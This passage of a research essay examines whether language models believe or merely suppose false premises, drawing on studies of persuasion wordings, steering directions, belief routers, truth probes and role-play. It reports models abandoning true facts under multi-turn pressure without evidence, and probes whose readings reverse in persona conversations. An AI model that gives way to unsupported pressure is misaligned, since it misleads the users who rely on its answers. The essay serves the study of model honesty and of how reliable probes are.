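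Six wordings persuaded the 16 models more than chance would predict: formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", sentences written as if for a child, and suppositions such as "Suppose London is the capital of France". Four did worse than chance: questions ("Isn't London the capital of France?"), hedged claims ("might be"), reports of someone else's beliefs ("My brother believes..."), and counterfactuals such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France".

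The study included hypothetical wordings, and their results show why the measure is hard to interpret. A model that says London is the capital after "Suppose London is the capital of France" has done what the user asked, but the same answer after "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London" may mean that its belief has changed. The measure counts both as following the context. The counterfactual doesn't say that London is the capital or ask anyone to suppose so, so models were right to follow it less.

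Some of these results fit a model that weighs evidence, since an atlas is better evidence than somebody's brother. But talking to models like children was among the most persuasive wordings, even though "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" is no better evidence than the plain statement. That looks more like obedience. However, obedience doesn't easily explain why models trained to follow instructions mostly went along with the prompt less, although Qwen3-8B went along 18.1% more after such training.

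### Recalling, copying and choosing

According to Minder and colleagues, a model answering a question when the prompt contradicts what it learned must at least recall an answer from its weights, find an answer in the context, and choose between them. To study the choice on its own, they gave models the same false statement and question with either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". A model passed only if it answered correctly under both instructions. After some training on the task, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma passed 85% to 95% of the time.

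The researchers then looked for the layers in Llama 3.1 8B that determine whether it answers from the prompt or from what it learned. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied the output of its attention heads from one run into the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16, out of 32, was enough to switch the answer from "London" to "Paris" or back. But "London" remained improbable until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to determine which source to use, and later ones retrieve the answer. Recalling an answer and taking one from the prompt relied on partly different layers, though both needed layer 24.

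The choice turned out to depend largely on one number. We can picture an activation as an arrow h in a space with thousands of dimensions. Minder and colleagues found a direction u in that space, of length 1, such that how far h extends along u indicates whether the model will follow the context. They could then remove the instruction from the prompt and set that distance themselves:

new h = h − (u · h)u + c·u

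The middle term removes h's component along u, and the last term adds a chosen amount c. With c = 6 the model should answer "London", and with c = −6 it should answer "Paris". This worked for 83% of pairs, compared with 95% when the model had the written instruction. In the ordinary version of Llama, which hadn't been trained on the task, the same direction worked for 73% of pairs. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral.

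A model that answers "London" therefore still has the answer "Paris", because turning this knob can make it answer "Paris" with the false statement still in the context. This fits supposition and obedience well, but it doesn't rule out a change of belief, since someone who learns that a friend has moved to Leeds can still remember the old address.

The knob may well have the same setting whatever the model's reason for following the context. The researchers found it by contrasting two instructions, and nobody seems to have checked whether its setting differs between a supposition and a credible report. It also works better when the model can copy the answer than when it has to reason from the claim. For example, if the prompt includes (5 + 1) / 2 = 7, the model only has to repeat the 7, but if it includes 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to work out that half of 8 is 4. People suppose things to see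 what follows, so a control that mainly governs copying can't fully explain supposition.

### Anna's cup

A model also has to keep conflicting claims apart when a story gives a character a false belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how models do this with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models could say both what Anna thinks and what colour the cup really is.

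Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions in the activations that controlled the answer about Anna. When they replaced the model's values along those directions with the values from a story with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour. The same directions controlled the answer about the cup's real colour, 87% to 95% as effectively in the three main models. The model therefore seems to store both colours in the same format, which the researchers call a value slot, and the slot doesn't determine whether a colour is part of what Anna believes or what is real.

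The model chooses between the cup's real colour and the colour Anna believes it is at the end of the question, in what the researchers call a router. They took activations from another text, about someone's belief about an object of a different colour, and inserted part of them into the last word of a question about the cup. Every time, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. It would have named the other object's colour if the insertion had carried over a colour. A separate router switched answers from belief to reality, and neither router could do much to switch answers in the other direction. When the researchers removed the belief router from OLMo-2, the model's accuracy on what Anna believed fell from 96% to zero.

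A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extends this to paintings, films, dreams, the past and hypotheticals such as "If things were different, the cup would be green". It tests the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's idea that all of these open a "mental space" in the same way. Formal semantics, by contrast, treats them separately because they obey different logics. In three small models, a router trained on one kind of space largely controlled the others. It scored between 0.71 and 0.89 on a scale where 0 is no better than a random choice of directions and 1 is as good as on the kind it was trained on.

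Models evidently use such a router for hypotheticals, so it could plausibly mark a supposition. "Sydney" could go into the slot for the capital, and the router could select it only while the supposition is in force. The router wouldn't distinguish a supposition from a film or a character's mistake, but an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model believes the claim may not need that distinction.

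The larger problem is that "reality" in these experiments means whatever the text presents as real. The researchers chose the colour of the cup, so the models had no learned knowledge about it. In a knowledge conflict, the prompt presents "The capital of France is London" as fact, so the model might route London as real without believing it. A researcher could test this by comparing "Suppose Sydney is the capital of Australia" with a credible report that the capital has moved there, and removing the router for hypotheticals in each case. If the removal made the model answer "Canberra" again after the supposition but not after the report, the router would be distinguishing the two.

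Such a test should include questions that require inference, because a model may not reason from the answer it reports. In one experiment, the text gave a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing one part of the activations always changed the colour that Qwen2.5-3B reported, but never the person it said should get the object. Changing another part always changed the person, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The two effects were less clearly separated in a second model, and the researchers had to intervene to separate them. Still, a model that says "Canberra" after a supposition ends could in principle go on reasoning as if the capital were Sydney.

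Models also had trouble with "might". Capable models handled most combinations of mental spaces almost perfectly, including "Alice used to believe the cup was blue". But when the text said that someone might believe the cup was blue and also that she believed it was red, they often gave red both for what she might believe and for what she did believe. A claim that the prompt offers only as a possibility may be harder for a model to keep separate than one it offers as a supposition.

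### Giving way under pressure

In the experiments described so far, models faced a single false statement. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with 16 models over many turns about claims that a person would hardly ever give up. They tried to get the models to accept that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model only repeats its training data, and used its earlier concessions against it, but offered no evidence for the false claims.

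All eight older models, released by October 2025, gave way on every claim, typically within three to eight turns. The eight newer models, from February 2026, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these resisted appeals to friendship, but they too eventually gave way, usually after conceding that they couldn't check their own training. Sokol and colleagues reported in a supplement to an earlier version of the paper that three of the newer models resisted on all five topics, so the result may depend on how long and how cleverly someone argues.

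The study by Sokol and colleagues doesn't show how often models gave way, because the researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once. They also counted models that suspended judgment but didn't accept the false claim. A philosophy student who has just read Descartes may say she can't be certain that the street exists, but she still looks both ways before crossing it. The researchers didn't give the models a task in which the shape of the Earth mattered, so they couldn't see whether models that expressed doubt would still act on what they had learned.

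They tried to rule out supposition. One of their prompts reads, "I am asking you to genuinely adopt my position, not merely entertain it", and they didn't count answers that the model framed as hypothetical. They acknowledge that a model could still be playing along without saying so. In one conversation, GPT-4o declared that the Earth is flat and then continued, "If the Earth is flat, then horizons are not curves but boundaries". That sounds more like exploring a supposition than like a change of belief.

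In at least some of these cases, the model seems likely to be obeying the prompt. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that when the small model Llama 3.2 3B changed its stated answer under persuasion, it did so at the first message 82.5% of the time. Asking models to state their confidence made them give way sooner. Extra training on resisting persuasion brought GPT-4o-mini to 98.6% robustness, while Llama models remained highly susceptible. Since training can sometimes make a model resist arguments, a model that holds out longer than another doesn't necessarily believe the claim more firmly.

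### Taking the claim away

In all of these experiments, the false claim or the pressure was still in the context when the model answered, so the results can't show whether the model would have stuck to the claim after that influence was removed. The same is true of false claims that developers write into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

As with the discharge test, starting a new conversation wouldn't show whether the model had believed the claim or merely supposed it, because the model would very probably answer "Paris" either way.

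It would be more informative to continue the conversation and remove one possible reason at a time. After the model answers "London", the researcher could make several copies of the conversation. In one, the encyclopedia publishes a correction. In another, the user says the exercise is over, and in a third, the user tells the model to stop following the document. The researcher could then narrow down the four explanations by checking which copies bring back "Paris". If they all do, the model may just be treating any interruption as a sign that its last answer was wrong, as the models in the retraction experiment seemed to do.

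## Truth probes read after a premise

Follow-up questions can narrow down why a model went along with a false claim, but they depend on the model's answers, and a model may answer as the user seems to want. A truth probe uses the model's internal activations instead. In several experiments, researchers put a premise before a statement and checked whether the probe's reading for the statement changed. These experiments are about as close as anyone has come to running the Ramsey test inside a model.

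### How researchers build a truth probe

Researchers start with statements they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each one through the model and record the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last word. The position matters because a model processes text from left to right. In "The Earth is round", the activation at "The" can't contain anything about the Earth's shape, but the activation at "round" can draw on the whole sentence. The probe receives only the recorded activation, and researchers adjust it until it gives numbers close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.

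Many probes rely on a single direction in the space of activations. The simplest way to find one is to take the average activation for true statements and subtract the average for false ones. Suppose each activation had only two numbers (real ones have thousands), and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction would be (2, −1). To score an activation, you multiply each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the direction and add the results. The average true statement scores 5 and the average false one scores 0. A new statement with the activation (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is closer to 5, so it counts as true.

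A probe might learn the quirks of one topic, so researchers usually test it on a topic they left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, did this with LLaMA 30B. Their probes followed a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which uses a small neural network instead of a single direction. The probes classified 69% to 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

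### Truth, or something that goes with it

Levinstein and Herrmann nevertheless doubt that such probes find truth, because the probes do so badly on negated sentences. They added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the ordinary versions of the science facts, but accuracy on negated science facts rose only from about 40% to between 53% and 60%. A probe could therefore be trained on "The Earth orbits the Sun" and still do little better than chance on "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun".

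Lennart Bürger and colleagues later dealt with negation by using two directions instead of one, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a broader objection. Researchers can only train a probe on sentences they can label with confidence, and the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online, appear in textbooks and match what most people believe. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed", or even "believed by a certain person", could score as well on the usual tests as one that detects truth.

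Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that trains a probe without labels. The probe gives a statement and its negation numbers that should add up to 1 without both being 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had often just learned which sentence contained the negation. They also argue that this kind of coherence could never be enough to show that a probe measures truth, because other probabilities also add up to 1, such as the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both.

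Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing tips from his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts are excellent, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate information from activations that the model uses in some other way or doesn't use at all.

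The main worry is still that a probe may detect whether a statement is true according to the text rather than whether the model believes it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar problem with instructions. A probe trained only on cases where the model complies can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model was instructed to give. The activations may still contain information about what is true, which a different linear probe could recover.

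Instructions can also change the truth direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that simply asking a model to evaluate whether a statement is correct significantly affected the directions and how well they generalized. The directions also emerged in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. A researcher who reads only one layer could therefore miss a change visible in another.

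### Why a model would keep track of truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that a program that only predicts text learns to mark sentences as true or false because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that has registered the first statement as false can better predict what comes next.

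They built a very small network to test whether this was enough. Each training example contained two facts, such as France's capital and Churchill's nationality. Either both answers were right, or both were random. A network can predict the second answer better if it uses the first fact to identify which kind of example it has. With many possible answers, this saves one bit of information per example when half the examples are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

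Even when 99% of the training examples were true, the network eventually developed a linear separation between true and false. This took about 7,500 batches of training, although the network had memorised the right answers within about 1,000. Around the same time the separation appeared, the network began to assign a lower probability to a right answer after a wrong one. In the simplest version, it did this by comparing its predicted answer with the one in the text. When the two matched, they largely cancelled out, and a standard step that rescales activations to a fixed length then made the next prediction more confident.

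Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism, and probably not the only one. Real text is much messier, and in their network "true" just meant the most frequent answer in training. But they found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, using sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct answer in the next sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower than after true sentences. Pushing the model's activations in the "true" direction tended to raise this probability again, even after false sentences.

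If they are right, a truth direction may partly reflect what sort of text the model is reading. This could also explain why a probe's reading changes after a false premise. Someone who supposes that Sydney is Australia's capital, or is persuaded of it by a news report, stays just as sure that Paris is France's capital. If a model becomes less sure about Paris, neither supposition nor an ordinary change of belief explains it well. The model may be treating the whole text as unreliable.

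### The Ramsey test inside a model

The Ramsey test asks what you would think of a conclusion after adding a premise to your beliefs. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used truth probes to compare a model's readings for a conclusion, or hypothesis, with and without a premise. They took three readings, where h is the hypothesis and q is the premise:

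- p(h) is the reading for the hypothesis with no premise.
- p(h; q+) is the reading after the text calls the premise correct.
- p(h; q−) is the reading after the text calls the premise incorrect.

Each reading combines two versions of the hypothesis, one ending in "is correct" and the other in "is incorrect". If a probe gives 0.8 to the first version and 0.3 to the second, the reading is (0.8 + (1 − 0.3)) / 2 = 0.75.

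The premise effect, PE, is the difference that an affirmed premise makes:

PE = p(h; q+) − p(h)

In an invented example, the premise is "Bats are mammals" and the hypothesis is "Bats feed their young on milk". If the hypothesis has a reading of 0.60 on its own and 0.80 after "The statement 'Bats are mammals' is correct", the premise effect is 0.20.

The correct reading is less clear after "The statement 'Bats are mammals' is incorrect". If the model accepts the text, the premise provides no support, so the reading should be 0.60 or lower. But if the model relies on its own estimate of the premise, and has learned that bats are mammals, the reading should still be 0.80.

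Schouten and colleagues measure departures from these two patterns with two error scores:

E3 = (p(h; q−) − p(h)) / PE, or 0 if that is negative

E4 = the size of (p(h; q−) − p(h; q+)) / PE, ignoring its sign

E3 is based on the assumption that the model should accept what the text says, and E4 on the assumption that it should use its own estimate. The table gives both scores for three possible readings in the bat example.

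| Reading after "is incorrect" | E3 | E4 | What the model seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 | Takes the text at its word |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Mostly takes the text at its word |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | Uses its own estimate |

Both scores count errors, so a model that takes premises as stated has a low E3 and a high E4. No model can score zero on both unless the premise makes no difference, in which case the scores are meaningless.

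We'd expect a low E3 from a model that supposes whatever the text states, but also from one that believes it. A low E4 suggests that the model has done neither. The scores can therefore show whether a model has adopted a premise, but not whether it believes the premise or merely supposes it.

### What Llama 2 and OLMo did with premises

Schouten and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in current models.

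They used two kinds of material. One was school science questions, with premises such as "December is during the winter for New York" and a proposed answer as the hypothesis. The other described pictures that the model couldn't see. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet". The table shows average readings from the most accurate layer of Llama 2 7B, using one type of probe trained on hypotheses with affirmed premises.

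| Hypothesis and premise | Science questions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the premise, premise called correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Supported by the premise, premise called incorrect | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Contradicted by the premise, premise called incorrect | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Contradicted by the premise, premise called correct | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The readings clearly changed with the premises, even for probes trained on hypotheses alone. On the science questions, one of these probes rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when the premise supported the hypothesis and fell to 0.24 when the premise contradicted it. So a direction found using plain statements doesn't measure the model's opinion independently of the context.

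On the science questions, calling a premise incorrect removed most of its effect, and the error scores were 0.08 for E3 and 1.16 for E4. The model mostly accepted what the text said about the premise. The picture results showed the opposite pattern, with 0.79 for E3 and 0.28 for E4. It seems likely that the reading responded to the mention of children playing in water, whether or not the text called the description correct. These scores would also fit a model relying on its own estimate of the premise, but the model couldn't see the picture and had no way of knowing whether it showed four children. The probe was also trained only on affirmed premises, so it couldn't learn how the word "incorrect" should change its reading. A low E4 is therefore good evidence that the model has an independent opinion of a premise only when it could have formed one.

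Irrelevant text also changed the probes' readings substantially. The researchers replaced each premise with an unrelated one or with strings of random letters. For probes trained on hypotheses alone, these replacements typically moved the reading about as much as the real premise had. On Llama 2 13B, random letters moved one otherwise accurate probe's reading 1.8 times as much as the real premise did. Training with premises helped, but an unrelated premise still had roughly half to four-fifths of the effect of a relevant one. A change in a probe's reading after "Suppose Sydney is the capital" therefore means little until it has been compared with the change after an unrelated premise, such as "Suppose the bus is late".

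In OLMo's later layers, the version trained to follow instructions leaned more towards E4 errors than the ordinary version did, meaning it was more inclined to take premises as stated. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. This could mean the model has become better at going along with a premise, as an assistant should when a user asks it to suppose something, but the probe would give the same reading if the model had become more gullible.

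They also took premises that the text had called correct and, inside Llama 2 13B, pushed their activations along the truth direction towards "false". Hypotheses that followed from those premises became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that the premises contradicted became more probable. The model therefore seems to use a premise's position along this direction when it evaluates what follows. But the premises themselves had raised the readings of the most accurate probes by about 20 to 40 points, so the direction probably carries only part of their influence.

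Schouten and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, every layer at which a probe did better than chance was sensitive to the premises. They had looked for a layer that kept the model's original opinion while others took account of the premise, which would have let a researcher read both and compare them.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) suggest that adding context makes probes hard to interpret partly because it changes the direction that separates true from false responses in a model's activations. They had four newer models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, agree or disagree with a statement, and subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. They compared this difference, which they call a truth vector, with and without relevant context. The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and much closer in the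 middle layers, though never quite aligned. In three of the four models, the angle between them grew again in later layers. Context that contradicted what a model had learned turned the vector further than context that agreed with it.

A probe trained without context still measures along the direction it learned. If the truth vector turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length, the gap between true and false along that direction halves, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The reading could therefore move towards the middle even though the model separates true from false as clearly as before. Context usually made true and false easier to tell apart. Researchers who see a weaker reading after a false premise should check whether a probe trained on statements with premises gives the same result before concluding that the model has become less sure.

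### Beliefs in the company of other beliefs

Schouten and colleagues gave each hypothesis premises that bore directly on it. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead combined each of a model's beliefs with every other statement in the same domain that the model didn't reject. They adapted Leitgeb's stability theory, which requires a belief to stay probable enough under such conditions, and turned it into a score:

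γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

P is the belief, x is any other statement the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is a threshold. Suppose there are 200 such statements, and support for "The city of Surat is located in India" stays above the threshold given 176 of them. The belief's stability is then 176 / 200 = 0.88.

The probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, which the researchers treat as belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. They trained it to recognise "neither" using claims about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The threshold is the lowest "true" probability that any of the model's beliefs received. With three options, it can be as low as one third.

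To estimate Pr(P | x), they used a probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P". They labelled its training examples with a three-valued logic developed by William Cooper and John Cantwell. In this logic, the conditional is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise it has the same value as P. This avoids one assumption behind Lewis's result, that a conditional is an ordinary proposition, but it doesn't make the probe's reading a conditional probability.

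Dies and colleagues mainly measure the probability of "true", which can differ from the conditional probability. For a fair die, "Given that it landed on an even number, it landed on six" is true with probability 1/6, false with probability 2/6, and neither with probability 3/6. Their measure would be 1/6, but the conditional probability is 1/3 because it leaves out odd numbers. They chose their measure so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count against a belief.

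So doubt about the premise can lower the score even when the premise is irrelevant. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to P and 0.7 to an unrelated premise x. If its readings were coherent, "Given x, P" would get only 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A coherent reading could never be higher than the one for P alone, however strongly x supported P. The measure is therefore better suited to finding beliefs that a premise weakens than conclusions that it supports. A second measure, which leaves out the "neither" cases, ranked beliefs in a broadly similar way, but its scores were much closer to 1.

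They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. They calculated each model's mean stability, and the median of these means was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for what medicines treat and 0.74 for word definitions. The exact values depend on the choice of measure and probe, but city locations had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models. This makes sense, because there is less room for doubt about which country Surat is in than about whether a violin is a string instrument or merely has strings.

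A model's confidence in a belief, measured as the probability it gave to the belief on its own, predicted less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or unstable for their level of confidence across different models. The correlations between models were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31, but 99% of them were positive. Some of this agreement could come from the shared method and the wording of the statements.

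In every combination of model and domain, the readings for at most 0.21% of pairs obeyed the rules of three-valued probability exactly. But the typical violation was small. Making the probabilities coherent would have meant adjusting each one by about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. Even a small adjustment could move a probability across the threshold, though, so the stability scores might change.

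Dies and colleagues also checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that a model held with similar confidence but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged it three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the model's probability for its original answer moved more for the less stable beliefs. The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points per challenge across the three domains. The confidence interval was wholly positive in only 11 combinations, wholly negative in one, and included zero in the other 24. Movement in either direction counted, including when a model became surer of its answer.

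This is reasonable evidence that the score measures something about how firmly a model holds a belief. It's a weaker test of whether the model believes a claim or merely supposes it, because the statements x include only things the model already believes or has no view about. The difference between belief and supposition matters most for premises the model believes are false, and the test leaves these out. For example, it would exclude "Given that Sydney is the capital of Australia" for any model that knows it isn't.

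### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

In an earlier study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) did give models a context full of claims that aren't true of the real world. They compared familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", with invented claims like the one about Norminsk. They put 100 statements of one kind into the prompt and then asked whether a real fact was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when a model had accepted the fact without these statements but no longer accepted it with them. The table gives the median share of accepted facts that 21 models retracted.

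| Statements in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |
| Fictional, whether or not true within the story | 27% | 34% |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of real names and words | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of fictional names and words | 53% | 67% |

The models therefore gave up about half of their accepted facts about cities after reading about places that don't exist. No rule for supposition justifies this, because the claim that Norminsk is in Jamoates is compatible with everything a model knows about Surat. A model that comes to believe or suppose the claim should still accept that Surat is in India. The result fits better with the idea that a false or strange context makes a model treat the text as unreliable. A hundred unfamiliar claims might also suggest that the user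 expects answers like "neither true nor false". Familiar fiction had less effect, perhaps because models have seen many texts in which Bikini Bottom appears alongside ordinary facts.

The study also included probes, which had much lower retraction rates, at under 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. For the probes, the researchers relabelled the fictional or invented claims as true in the training data instead of putting them in the prompt. They then retrained the probe and applied it to the same activations as before. The low rates show that relabelling some examples hardly changed how the probe classified real facts. To find out whether the models kept their beliefs while changing their answers, the researchers would have had to read a fixed probe while the 100 statements were in the prompt.

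### Reading the premise itself

Readings taken after a premise measure how strongly the model supports a claim given that premise. They don't reveal whether the model believes the premise. Suppose one model has read a convincing report that Australia's capital has moved to Sydney, and another has only been asked to suppose so. Both should strongly support "Foreign embassies will open in Sydney", so p(h; q+) would be high for both.

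A researcher could instead apply the probe to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" while the supposition still holds. But a high reading wouldn't show that the model had been convinced, because even probes trained on plain statements respond to what the text presents as true.

The model may well still represent the real answer. When a small model read a later mention of an object, Steele and colleagues could recover from its activations both the object's real colour and its colour in a painting, dream or hypothetical. This suggests that researchers could train a better probe by including many prompts in which a supposition conflicts with the facts, and labelling every statement by whether it is actually true. "Sydney is the capital" would be labelled false even in prompts that suppose it, so the probe could no longer succeed by detecting what the text presents as true.

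But such a probe might miss a real change in belief. If it detected what the model had learned about Australia in training, it would still read "false" for the model that sincerely believed the news report. Researchers would therefore also need to test the probe on models that have come to believe something false.

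## Truth probes read during role-play and long conversations

A model can also go along with a false claim because it is playing a character. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that light travels through the aether, an invisible medium that physicists of the time believed in, even though nobody told the model to suppose it exists. Two groups of researchers have read truth probes while models played characters. One found that the readings hardly changed, and the other found that they reversed.

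### What a change of role should do to a probe

Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot has no settled character, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. You tell the chatbot to think of an object, and when you give up guessing, it names one that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well, so it had not chosen one beforehand. Likewise, it can continue a conversation as any of the many characters that fit what has been said so far, and each new line narrows the range. They see no true voice behind the characters and write that "it is role-play all the way down". For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say that France are the champions. On this view, it is playing a well-informed person from the standpoint of 2018 rather than asserting a falsehood in good faith, as a person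 might.

Marks and colleagues also treat the assistant as a character, but they compare the model to an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have planned the mistake or may believe it herself. A probe might therefore pick up what the author believes or what the character believes.

A truth probe might also pick up how reliable the speaker is. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises an argument by Joshi and colleagues that models learn from their training text to group truthful and untruthful personas. A probe sensitive to that grouping would change its reading for everything an unreliable character says.

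| What the probe picks up | A falsehood the character believes | Plain facts the character accepts |
|---|---|---|
| What the author knows | Still reads as false | Still read as true |
| What the character thinks | Reads as true | Still read as true |
| How reliable the speaker is | Reading shifts | Readings shift too |

The persona account allows either of the first two rows, depending on what the probe has learned to detect. If everything a model says is role-play, the model has no opinion of its own for a probe to find, and the middle row is the natural prediction. But Shanahan and colleagues take no position on what a model represents internally, and a model without beliefs could still need to keep track of the facts, if only to write a convincing character who gets them wrong.

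### Opposite day, qualia and chakras

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and added each possible answer in turn, as though Gemma had given it. They recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a probe on these activations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

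To summarise the readings, they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's for each question and added up the results. They call this total the margin. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1, the question about sound adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2. A negative margin means that the probe mostly reads the wrong answers as factual.

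In the researchers' first test, the user told Gemma that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two sample answers followed, one of which claimed that all the Fortune 500 companies were in Antarctica. After these three exchanges, the probe's margin was negative on science questions it hadn't trained on. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, and the researchers found the same pattern in Qwen3 14B. Gemma did as the user asked, and its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%.

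Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. That is far more plausible than Gemma changing its belief about the vacuum of space. The researchers therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day versions of the questions included, still labelled by their real answers. The new probe could succeed only by finding a direction that still tracked the true answers when the game reversed Gemma's replies.

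They then tried the new probe on two longer conversations. One, taken from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, but the researchers pasted them in as though it had.

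The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but it became negative for questions about the topic under discussion. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracy figures show.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
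| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

This fits a probe that picks up what the current character thinks. If Gemma had started treating the text as unreliable, the probe's readings on general facts should have worsened too. The readings also reversed when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it, so the result isn't limited to pasted conversations.

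The consciousness questions are an awkward test, though. One of them is "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences such as the taste of coffee. The researchers count "no" as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute. The word "you" is also ambiguous. If Gemma is playing a conscious machine, "yes" is true of the character, even if it is false of Gemma. The chakras conversation is better evidence because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

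Another conversation shows that this probably wasn't a change of belief. A large model wrote an argument in which one copy of a language model insists that it is conscious and another denies it. The probe's readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the swings come from role-playing a position, which seems right, since people in an argument don't usually change their minds with every turn. A single exchange at the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user mentions an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers, also moved the readings a good way back, though not enough to make the margin positive again.

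Openly fictional stories are the most useful comparison for telling supposition from belief. In one conversation, the user asks for a story and the model replies with one about a civilisation living inside the sun. The readings for questions about such a civilisation hardly changed afterwards. The readings changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's own name becomes conscious, but much less than after the conversation about consciousness. A context full of false claims is therefore not enough to reverse the readings, even when the model appears to have written those claims itself.

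Gemma may have kept the stories separate because they were labelled as fiction, or because they were over by the time the questions were asked. In the chakras conversation, the pretence was unannounced and the self-proclaimed god was still speaking, so either difference could explain the result. Labelling may not be enough, because the original probe reversed during opposite day even though everyone knew it was a game. A better comparison would open the chakras conversation with "Let's pretend" and ask the questions before the pretence ended.

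### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they collected 120 false claims that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Since all the claims are false, any difference between the two sets should come from what the persona thinks.

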